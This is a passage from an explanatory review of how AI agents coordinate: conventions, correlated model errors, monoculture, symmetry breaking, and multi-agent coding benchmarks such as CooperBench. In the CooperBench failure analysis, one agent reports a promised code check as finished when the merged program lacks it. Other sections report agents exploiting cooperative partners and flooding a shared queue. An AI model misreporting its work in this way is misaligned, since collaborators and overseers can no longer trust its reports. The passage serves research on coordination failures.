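| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The two-player cross-play score of 24.45 beat the previous best of 24.30, set by a specialised algorithm. In some Overcooked kitchens, cross-play kept improving as the bonus coefficient rose to 0.5, and earlier work had used at most 0.1. The agents did not need a list of symmetries, but their developers would still have to choose similar settings, because Hanabi agents trained with different bonuses were almost fully compatible only if the bonuses were both large and close together.

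The method can fail when good cooperation requires a reliable partner. In another example, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light for free, show Bob the animal for a deduction from the reward, or end the game for a reward of 1. Pairs trained separately may use opposite light codes, so strangers do best if Alice shows the animal. With a deduction of 3, this earns them 7, and agents trained with the large bonus learn to do it. With a deduction of 8, showing the animal would still earn 2, but a noisy Bob guesses wrongly too often, so Alice learns to end the game. The method would also fail in the lever game. With a nearly random partner, the odd lever earns slightly less than the others, so agents would rank the nine equal levers highest and match only one time in nine.

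In Yokai, a newer cooperative game, Forkel and colleagues closed the gap only by raising the bonus so far that agents could no longer learn effectively. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues tested Other-Play on the same game in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026). Researchers usually run one program with different random seeds, but separate companies would write separate programs. Wolski and colleagues therefore created 22 versions of the program, varying details such as the network and the learning-rate schedule, and trained eight agents with each. They kept the 11 versions that scored at least 5 in self-play. In cross-play, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions, a difference well within the margin of error.

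This supports using different random seeds as an easy substitute for separate programs, at least for Other-Play in this game. However, one team made all the versions from the same base algorithm, and independent companies might describe the game's symmetries differently or choose another algorithm. The 2026 paper *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* distinguishes ordinary cross-play from tests between agents trained with different algorithms, which are closer to what a deployed agent would face.

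Another approach is to train an agent with a varied population of partners instead of suppressing arbitrary conventions. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, argue that this often fails to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners. They instead virtually block parts of the environment to expose an agent to many kinds of imperfect partner, and report better results with both programs and people as partners. Good tests also have to vary the agent's role, because an agent with a limited view may do well in one starting position and badly in another. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) describes a protocol in which an agent plays 12 unfamiliar partners, with five episodes in each of two starting positions.

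### Two sets of driving rules

Hammond and colleagues tested whether language models could fail in the same way. In their scenario, an emergency vehicle approached two cars from behind on a two-lane road. GPT-4 Vision described the scene to two copies of GPT-3.5, each of which chose an action for one car, such as moving to the right lane. The researchers had fine-tuned one copy on American rules, which require drivers to yield to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which in their version require yielding to the left. They counted a failure whenever conflicting moves blocked the emergency vehicle.

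The specialised models failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while two copies of GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning failed in only two of 40. The difference is too large to be chance, but its cause is uncertain. Hammond and colleagues do not report testing two models fine-tuned on the same country's rules, so it is hard to separate the effect of clashing rules from any general damage done by fine-tuning. The unspecialised models also had an advantage, because copies of one model may choose the same side without any agreed rule.

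The experiment shows how this failure can arise but does not measure how often it would happen on real roads. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment leaves out complex sensors and continuous control. It also used GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models, and a real car should follow the rules of the country it is in, wherever it was made. The danger is more plausible where there is no public rule and each company has trained its systems to follow its own.

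### One-word messages in a stag hunt

Language models can often coordinate by talking. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested this in a four-player stag hunt. If all four hunted stag, each earned 10 points. If anyone chose hare, the hare hunters earned 3 and the stag hunters nothing. Stag is therefore the better choice only if there is more than a 30% chance that all three partners hunt it. If they choose independently, each must be about 67% likely to do so.

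The players were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. In some groups, all four models came from different families, and in others there were two pairs, each from one family. Before choosing, players in half of the conditions could send everyone a single word that did not commit them to anything. The rates of stag hunting were:

| Group | No messages | One-word messages |
|---|---|---|
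| Four different families | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two same-family pairs | 52.2% | 100% |

In the paired groups, average earnings over three rounds rose from 17.9 to the maximum of 30. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that models from one family may share habits that make coordination easier. If so, the lack of statistical independence would help, since correlated choices make it more likely that everyone hunts stag together. But these groups still contained two families, so the 52.2% does not measure how well four models from a single family would do.

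The words were useful even though nothing enforced them. A hare hunter earns 3 whatever the others do, so it has no reason to trick them into hunting stag. The prompts may also have contributed, because each model read before sending a word that its goal was to help the players coordinate. The version without messages lacked this instruction. A better comparison would give both groups this instruction but deliver the messages to only one.

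Talking was less reliable in a game where players could gain by exploiting others. Four players could contribute tokens to a shared pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. They could then pay to punish one another. One-word messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of what players could give, but average earnings fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. According to Madmoun and Lahlou, players who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

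Madmoun and Lahlou repeated the version of the game with a multiplier of 4 using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview, and found that messages raised contributions from zero to 100%. In this version, each contributed token returned exactly one token to the player who gave it, so players lost nothing by contributing. The result shows that stronger models can use a message to coordinate, but not that they would still contribute if they could earn more by keeping their tokens. The reported earnings are also doubtful, since 480 tokens correspond to six rounds of full contributions, while the game was meant to last ten.

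### How a group forms a convention

Agents can also develop a convention by responding to one another. Suppose a group of cars meets on the narrow road, and each car adopts the side that most of the group used in the previous round. All the cars will then settle on the side that started with a majority. If the first choices are random, left and right are equally likely to win, so two groups that form separately have an even chance of being incompatible. With nine equally good conventions, the chance of a clash would be 8/9.

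The language models in the stag hunt soon formed a convention of sending the word "stag", though some began with "together", "cooperate" or "hunt". "Stag" made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the word's success to its naming the action directly. The choice was therefore much less arbitrary than choosing which side of the road to drive on. The models had learned from large amounts of human text, and their prompts used the same names for the actions, so they shared the kind of labels that the lever game rules out. Their convergence on "stag" is weak evidence that they could settle on one of several equally meaningless words.

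Reinforcement learners can form and change conventions too. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Raphael Köster and colleagues in which such agents switched conventions, even when coordination required them to do somewhat worse on their own objectives. They also cite work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showing that rules with no direct effect on payoffs can help a group cope with uncertainty by giving its members more information.

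An agent that enters an established group must work out which convention is in use. Du and colleagues describe one method, in which developers prepare a policy for each of several types of partner. The agent observes a new partner's actions, judges the partner's type and switches to the matching policy. For example, a car that keeps left could learn that its partner keeps right after the two block each other once. This works if the partner's policy stays fixed, but not if both cars switch sides at once.

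## Copies of one model that make the same choice

Two cars that both switch sides whenever they block each other will never pass, and cars that run the same program are likely to do this. Their designer has relied on the statistical assumption that agents' choices and errors are uncorrelated. Two copies of a deterministic program that start in the same state and receive the same input take the same action. If the result looks the same to both, they are in identical states again and take the same next action. A more sophisticated program would not help, because any reasoning that leads one copy to wait leads the other to wait too. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, credit this classical result to Dana Angluin's 1980 work on networks of processors.

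Random choice can separate the copies, but only slowly. Suppose ten agents each pick one of ten slots, independently and with equal probability. Of the 10¹⁰ possible combinations, only 10! = 3,628,800 give every agent its own slot, so the agents avoid all collisions 0.036% of the time. Yuan and colleagues prove that no other probabilities would do better if all the agents use the same ones. When N agents draw independently from one distribution over K targets, the chance that they all choose different targets is at most

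(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

The limit applies to every model and every prompt. Agreement has no such limit, because the agents can all choose the same target with certainty.

If all ten agents draw again after every collision, they need about 2,800 rounds on average. If each agent that gets a slot to itself keeps it, and the others draw again from the remaining slots, the average falls to about five. This method requires the agents to see which slots are taken and to have separate sources of randomness, because copies that start their random number generators from the same seed would collide in every round.

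### What a hundred opinions are worth

Copies that check one another's work can fail together in the same way. Suppose n opinions each have an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation r. The average of the opinions then has variance σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n, while the average of m independent opinions has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

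m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

With n = 100 and r = 0.2, this is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. Adding more opinions would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 5 here.

Correlation can also make redundancy less effective. Suppose three copies each fail on 10% of tasks. An engineer who multiplies their failure rates expects all three to fail on 0.1% of tasks. But if the copies always succeed or fail together on a fifth of tasks and fail independently on the rest, the correlation r is 0.2 and all three fail on 2.08% of tasks, about 21 times as often.

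A risk estimate can get the average number of failures right and still badly underestimate the chance of many failures at once. If each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, the expected number of failures is ten. If failures are independent, the standard deviation is 3.1, and a day with 30 failures is extremely unlikely. If the correlation between any two agents' failures is r = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 32, and reserves that looked generous under independence may be far too small.

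The effective number describes the precision of an average, but Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that it does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. For example, 100 judges might each be right 70% of the time, with r = 0.2. If they all follow a single judgment on a fifth of the questions and err independently on the rest, the majority is right 94% of the time. If each judge instead has a 60% chance of error on the hardest 32% of questions and a 16% chance on the others, individual accuracy and r are the same, but the majority is right only about 69% of the time, slightly less often than a single judge.

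### Correlated errors across language models

Models make correlated errors even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies.

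Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72% of 1,000 items, barely more than the best single model, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. A third of the test items were among those on which people disagreed most, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

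Newer and more accurate models may share even more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues asked models which of two responses was better. Ten judges, made from five small models with two prompt styles each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, so voting added little. A mixed panel of eleven strong and weak models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time because the weaker judges made more mistakes.

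Ignoring the correlation also makes evaluations look more conclusive than they are. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, ten judges each voted on 100 pairs of responses. Counting all 1,000 votes as independent gave a statistically significant result in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each pair was counted once.

Some of this correlation may come from the questions, because models will fail together on questions that are hard for everyone even if they have nothing else in common. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, adjusted for question difficulty, the measured correlations shrank sharply and some became negative. However, they estimated difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so a blind spot shared by all the models looks like a hard question. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation almost disappeared, and it returned as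 they added models from other companies. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can explain away any pattern of agreement.

Kohli partly avoids this circularity by measuring difficulty by how much people disagreed. Difficulty then explained only 7–14% of the panel's shortfall, depending on how finely Kohli graded it. Whether the panel fails together because of difficulty or a shared blind spot hardly matters to someone who relies on its vote, but it does affect the remedy. A different model might correct a shared blind spot but would probably fail on a question that is hard for every model.

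### Algorithmic monoculture

The same problem arises when separate institutions adopt the same system, which is called algorithmic monoculture. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would.

Suppose four employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, independently of one another. All four reject the same good applicant only 0.16% of the time. A new screening program rejects 15% of good applicants, so each employer gains by adopting it. But if all four adopt it, they all reject the same people, and the share of good applicants whom every employer rejects rises to 15%.

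Kim and colleagues simulated such a market with real résumés. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 employers using models chosen at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable, so this gap does not measure error alone.

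Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because employers fill about as many jobs as before and applicants who get offers have more to choose from. Other harms are harder to offset. Hammond and colleagues note that agents built on a few similar models would share security vulnerabilities as well as biases, so an attack that works on one might work on many. They add that training models on other models' output could make the problem worse.

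### Copies that should cooperate

Correlated choices help when agents need to match, as they do on the narrow road. Douglas Hofstadter extended this idea to the prisoner's dilemma under the name superrationality. If two players know they reason identically, they can expect to make the same choice. With the payoffs used earlier, they get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect, so both should cooperate.

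Cooperation can be the better choice even when the copies are imperfect. If the partner makes the same choice with probability m, cooperation is worth 3m and defection is worth m + 5(1 − m), so cooperation is better when m exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. This calculation assumes that m applies to whichever action the agent picks, which is disputed. A game theorist can reply that the partner's action is already settled, and that defection is worth more whatever that action is. A developer who chooses one policy for both copies avoids this dispute, because a policy that cooperates with copies of itself does better than one that defects against them.

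Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested whether language models can use this kind of reasoning. They ran 13 models on games with a single round and no messages. Each copy learned that the other players ran the same model, received instructions to maximise its own reward, and stated a probability for each action. The researchers rotated the action labels so that a habit of choosing the first option would not look like coordination. The score compares the players' total payoff a with three benchmarks: N at the worst symmetric equilibrium, O at the best outcome and W at the worst outcome. It equals

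(a − N)/(O − N) if a is at least N, and (a − N)/(N − W) if a is lower.

On the narrow road, N is 1, O is 2 and W is 0, so cars that pass 75% of the time would score 0.5. Two cars that always keep left are in a Nash equilibrium and score 1, so a positive score does not always mean beating every Nash equilibrium.

Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, which their developers host online, came close to the best outcome in several of the seven types of two-player game. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 1.00 in five types. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, including the prisoner's dilemma. Of the other 11 models, all small ones that anyone can download, some did well in the stag hunt, but several scored below −0.5 in games where the players had to choose different actions.

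Sinishaw and colleagues' own results suggest that the copies had a player number to break the tie, although they attribute those low scores to the lack of one. A limit proved by Yuan and colleagues implies that two agents that use the same probabilities can't score above zero in the simplest game of this type. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, so its two copies must have behaved differently, most likely because the experiment assigned them the roles of Player 1 and Player 2. The stronger model may have used these roles while the weaker ones ignored them.

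Scores were much lower in games between two teams of two or three agents each. With two actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 0.59 in a game where each team had to reach a target number, but most models scored below zero in three of the six types of game. With three actions, nearly all scores fell below zero, and the highest was 0.24. The number of actions alone does not explain the drop, because two-player scores stayed fairly stable with up to ten actions. Sinishaw and colleagues left the hosted models out of the team games because of the cost, so the results do not show whether the strongest models' scores would drop too.

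Telling a model that its partner is a copy can also make coordination worse. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) used the cat-and-dog game described earlier, in which showing Bob the animal loses 5 points and turning on the light is free. GPT-5.2 showed the animal about 75% of the time. When told that Bob was an identical copy, it did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light for both cats and dogs, which gave Bob no information. Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned on the light for a cat, so its copies did understand each other. In this game, being paired with a copy helps only if the model already has a stable convention.

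### The symmetry trap

Many tasks require agents to act alike at some moments and differently at others. Yuan and colleagues use the term "symmetry trap" for cases where similar agents make the same choice when they should divide the work, and also fail to converge when they should work together.

The DivvyBench test environment gives two agents ten steps to take eight targets, and the agents can't message each other. An agent can take a competitive target only if the other agent doesn't choose it in the same step. A cooperative target can be taken only if both agents choose it together. Mixed episodes contain both kinds of target. Both agents ran Qwen3.5-35B, with prompts that differed only in calling one "Leader" and the other "Follower".

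Yuan and colleagues compared six existing methods with their own, Theory of Scene. ReAct reasons about the visible situation, Focal picks whatever stands out most, and CFD rejects actions that rest on an arbitrary convention. Classic theory of mind, ProAgent and HypMinds all try to predict the other agent. Theory of Scene is a set of instructions that an agent follows at every step:

1. Decide whether the agents' roles already divide the work.
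2. Decide whether each target needs several agents at once, needs one agent alone, or has to wait for an earlier stage.
3. Work out a division of labour for the whole team, and take the part that belongs to one's own role.

The table gives the share of 150 episodes in which the agents took every target:

| Method | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
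| Focal | 47.3% | 42.0% | 50.0% |
| CFD | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% |
| Classic theory of mind | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| ProAgent | 68.7% | 72.0% | 34.7% |
| HypMinds | 66.0% | 62.0% | 47.3% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

After the first step, agents using the three predicting methods guessed their partner's next target correctly about 30% of the time in competitive episodes, where they most needed accurate predictions, compared with 74–92% in cooperative ones. Each agent was trying to predict a copy that was also trying to predict it.

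Yuan and colleagues designed both DivvyBench and the winning method, Theory of Scene, whose instructions name the kinds of target the benchmark contains. Those instructions could explain some of the near-perfect scores. But when they were added to classic theory of mind, it reached 88.7% on competitive targets and fell to 68.7% on cooperative ones, so the wording cannot fully explain the results. Theory of Scene also led on two established benchmarks. In one, five agents harvested from a shared resource for up to 12 rounds. The resource lasted 85% of that time on average with Theory of Scene, compared with 59% with CFD, the next best method. In the other, the cooking game Overcooked, its lead over the best alternative was much smaller.

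### Conformity in groups of Claude agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes similar behaviour in freer settings. In an early version of a shared programming project, 30 agents built on the same model started at once, and 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch (a separate line of work on the code). In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to build something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that could compile itself. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

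Similar agents that make identical demands on a limited resource can stop a system from working. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote programs that requested service 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. Incentives contributed to the congestion, since each agent had a reason to ask more often if the others did not, but the agents were also similar and found the same harmful tactic at about the same time.

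These are selected examples, with no human groups for comparison. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more because they will have different contexts and often run on different models.

Choosing at random can be safer than reasoning in such a queue. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) points out that independent random choices produce predictable overloads, while agents that reason similarly about a shared history tend to act together. If 100 agents each use a server with probability 0.6, an average of 60 use it at a time, with a standard deviation of about five. If they all reason identically from yesterday's load, either all 100 use it or none do.

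### Ways to break the symmetry

The simplest way to keep identical agents from making the same choice is to number them. Ten agents numbered from 1 to 10 can fill ten slots if each takes the slot with its own number. In DivvyBench, agents following Theory of Scene with no randomness and identical descriptions completed one in 150 competitive episodes. Labelling them A0 and A1 raised their success rate to 92.7%, and labelling them "Leader" and "Follower" raised it to 100%. The labels must be unique, and the agents need a common rule for using them and a common order for the slots. Someone also has to assign the labels, which is easy within one company's system but harder when the agents have no common operator.

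A shared random signal, such as a coin toss that both cars follow on the narrow road, lets agents make the same choice without a fixed convention. The coin alone cannot make identical agents choose differently, because both see the same result and respond the same way. At a junction, where one car must go first, the rule has to refer to something that distinguishes the cars, such as "on heads, the car from the north goes first".

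Private signals can do more. In a correlated equilibrium, a device draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and tells each agent only its own part. No agent can gain by disobeying, given what its instruction reveals about the others. Take the game of chicken with these payoffs:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

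If the drivers randomise independently, the equilibrium is for each to swerve two thirds of the time. They crash one time in nine and average 4.67 each. A public coin that decides who goes straight prevents crashes but gives each driver only 4.5 on average. A device can do better by picking one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability one third, and telling each driver only its own move. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so it gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by swerving. A driver told to swerve knows only that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so it expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from going straight. Both therefore obey, and each averages 5. The device must be able to reach each driver separately and privately, and both drivers must trust it.

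Varied context means giving copies different information, tools or instructions so that they choose differently. It needs no central device, but it separates the agents whether or not the task requires different choices. When Yuan and colleagues showed one ReAct agent the list of targets in reverse order, competitive success rose from 40.7% to 94.7%, while cooperative success fell from 96.7% to zero. Agents using Theory of Scene still achieved 99.3% success in the competitive task and 93.3% in the cooperative one, because they often sorted the targets by name and so recovered a common order.

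Different contexts do not guarantee different errors either. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, judges with different prompt styles shared as many errors as judges with the same style. Errors correlated at only 0.07 between the strongest models and the small ones, but using that independence means giving votes to weaker judges.

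## Language-model agents working on a shared task

Assigning each agent its own part of a job stops copies of a model from all choosing the same part, but the parts still have to fit together. Programmers have the same problem when two of them edit a program at the same time. Each works on a separate copy, and a tool such as Git then merges their changes. The merge fails if both have rewritten the same lines. Even if it succeeds, the merged program can be broken, for instance if one programmer renames a function that the other's new code calls by its old name.

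*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents can manage this. Its 652 tasks are based on 12 open-source code libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents start from the same version of a library, and each has to add a different feature. An agent sees only the description of its own feature and works in its own copy of the code, but it can message its partner at any time. Each agent can take at most 100 actions. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if every test passes.

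The features in each group are always compatible, because the researchers wrote a joint solution for every group. But the features overlap, and in 77% of the tasks the reference solutions for the two features conflict. The average feature changes only 52 lines of code, so the main difficulty should be coordination rather than programming.

For comparison, a single agent added both features. The coordination gap is its success rate minus that of the pair:

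| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Coordination gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 20 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 21 points |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 22 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 8 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 2 points |

Khatua and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent. The weakest model had the smallest gap between one agent and a pair because its success rate was already low with one agent. Among the other models, better programming skill did not prevent a large drop. MiniMax-M2 pairs completed only 39% as many tasks as one MiniMax-M2 agent, compared with 62% for the weaker Qwen3-Coder. The benchmark does not credit pairs for finishing faster.

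In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each added agent brought another feature that had to work, as the benchmark's design suggests, success would fall somewhat even without more interference. For example, if each agent's part had a 0.83 probability of working, independently of the others, two parts would both work 69% of the time, three 57% and four 47%. The observed rates for three and four agents are lower, which suggests a further loss from interference. The size of that loss is uncertain. None of the three percentages matches a whole number of successes out of 46, so each group size may have been tested on a different set of tasks.

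### Why messages did not raise success

Messages between the agents made merging easier. For GPT-5, an ordinary merge produced a program that passed the tests in 13.9% of tasks without messages and 20.4% with them. The benchmark then repairs conflicts by keeping both agents' versions of the conflicting lines or, if that fails, by having a small language model resolve them. After these repairs, messages made little difference, because they had mostly prevented conflicts that software could repair anyway. GPT-5's success rate was 27.9% with or without messages, and the average across all five models was 17.6% without them and 17.1% with them.

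The remaining failures concerned what the code did. Khatua and colleagues distinguish spatial coordination (agreeing who edits which lines) from semantic coordination (agreeing how the code should behave). In one task, two agents each had to add an option to a function that sorts items into groups. One option made the function distinguish uppercase from lowercase letters, and the other reversed the order of the groups. The agents exchanged ten messages, totaling over 3,000 words, almost entirely about line numbers. The first agent said that the uppercase/lowercase option should be off by default. The second agent, which had added both options to avoid a merge conflict, reported that it was on by default. Neither noticed the difference, and they failed the task.

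The instructions probably encouraged this focus on line numbers. They told the agents to prevent merge conflicts and to divide files by exact line ranges, but didn't tell them to agree on how the code should behave. Khatua and colleagues say that improving the prompt brought only marginal gains, but most of their improvements also concerned merge conflicts. Agents that sent a plan in their first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of tasks, compared with 51.5% for the rest. The early plans may not have caused this difference, since agents that plan early may differ in other ways.

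Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each one a cause:

- Expectation (42%): an agent hears what its partner is doing but proceeds as if that work will not exist. In one case, both agents announced their plans for the same file, and one then wrote its part as though the other's code would not be there.
- Commitment (32%): an agent does not do what it promised. One promised a check at particular lines and later reported it finished, but the merged program did not contain it.
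- Communication (26%): an agent leaves out information or fails to answer. One asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" and received no reply.

In the expectation failures, agents made a crude form of the strategic assumption by treating their partner's contribution as fixed at nothing. The ranking of the causes is uncertain because the percentages represent 21, 16 and 13 runs. The agents worked in separate copies of the code, so neither could check the other's claims by looking at its work, and this contributed to the first two causes. In the rare runs where agents coordinated well, they made specific agreements, such as which lines each would edit, and both confirmed them.

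### Newer models and enforced rules

Results with newer models are mixed. *Relic* (Du, Zhang et al., 2026) analysed published runs of GPT-5.5 on CooperBench. One agent completed 55.5% of the tasks and two agents working as equals completed 50.5%, a gap of 5 points, compared with 20 for GPT-5. This may overstate the progress, because the GPT-5.5 figure for equals comes from their best published arrangement, in which they apparently also had Git. When one agent led the other, the pair completed 61.8%, more than a single agent did. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no such progress, with one agent completing 26 of a set of 47 tasks and a pair only 13.

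Some failures came from flaws in the benchmark. Du and colleagues excluded 183 of the 652 tasks because the hidden tests required something that the instructions left open or contradicted. For example, an option was named "compress" in one feature's instructions but "compression" in the tests. On the excluded tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 51 times alone and 52 times as a pair, so the flaws lowered both scores but did not cause the gap between them. On the remaining 469 tasks, it completed 66.3% alone and 59.1% as a pair.

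Du and colleagues' system, Relic, addresses broken commitments. When agents run into the same problem repeatedly, they propose a rule, and the software enforces it if the group approves. One rule blocked any change to a shared interface until the agents had compared it with the written specification and tested the current code. With Relic, pairs of Opus 4.6 agents completed 28 of the 47 tasks, about as many as one agent did alone.

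Another of their experiments tested the content of the rules separately from their enforcement. New agents joined a software project that earlier agents had not worked on. They passed 25.4% of the tests without any inherited rules, 34.6% when they could read the rules, and 41.2% when the software also enforced them. Relic's developers also audited CooperBench, and Relic outperformed the team with a leader only after the audit's exclusions. Before the exclusions, Relic completed 63.0% of the tasks that both had attempted, and the team with a leader completed 63.5%.

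### Searching for flaws and building a game

CooperBench is hard because the agents depend on one another's code. Anthropic compared two ways of organising agents on a task with little such dependence, searching software for security flaws. In the first, researchers assigned each agent a separate part of the code to search. In the second, 45 agents were all told to search the same 15 open-source projects, and they shared a forum where they could divide the work and review each other's findings. A further agent decided which findings were real and new.

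With Claude Mythos Preview, the group with the forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. The separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. But the separate agents had to stay within each project's core code, and roughly half of the group's findings lay outside it. If only findings in the core code count, the group used about 200,000 tokens per flaw, including the tokens it used searching elsewhere. Anthropic considers the two yields comparable, which is reasonable because the figures are rough and the separate agents found few flaws.

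Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so each method found some that the other missed. The agents with the forum built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The experiment does not show how much the forum contributed, because those agents were also free to search wherever they liked. A fairer comparison would give 45 agents the same freedom but no forum.

Anthropic then gave groups of 10 to 80 agents a job with many dependencies: building a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. The agents had a forum and a shared store of code. To change the shared code, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed change that becomes part of the program only when someone merges it. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that the group merged and how much each agent worked on files that others had also written. For example, if an agent wrote 80 of the 100 lines in one file and 20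 of the 100 in another, other agents wrote 20% of the first file and 80% of the second. The agent's code sharing is the average of those two percentages, weighted by its own share of each file: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32%.

| Model | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few in large groups | Agents worked on the same files |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most | Very low |
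| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were merged into the game. The agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided such conflicts mainly by working in separate files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes.

A high merge rate is weak evidence of coordination, since agents that never edit the same file will have few merge conflicts. It is also weak evidence of success, because every group produced a bad game, with a confusing interface and a pace that did not suit human players. Anthropic also tried assigning roles and appointing one agent as chief executive, but neither made much difference.

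### Tasks that gain from more agents

Whether a team does better than one agent depends heavily on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic:

- One agent works alone.
- Independent agents work without contact, and a program joins their answers together.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns the work, checks it and combines it.
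- In a decentralised team, the agents debate as equals.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator and also lets the agents talk to one another.

The study covered 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same total budget for reasoning, so each member of a team had less to spend than an agent working alone. The average success rates for three of the arrangements were:

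| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |

Teams gained most over a single agent in financial analysis, where one agent could study a company's official filings while others examined news and operations. They lost most in the planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make an object by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory. Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent, scoring 35% in web research and 66% in office tasks.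 On average across all tasks and team arrangements, using a team barely changed performance.

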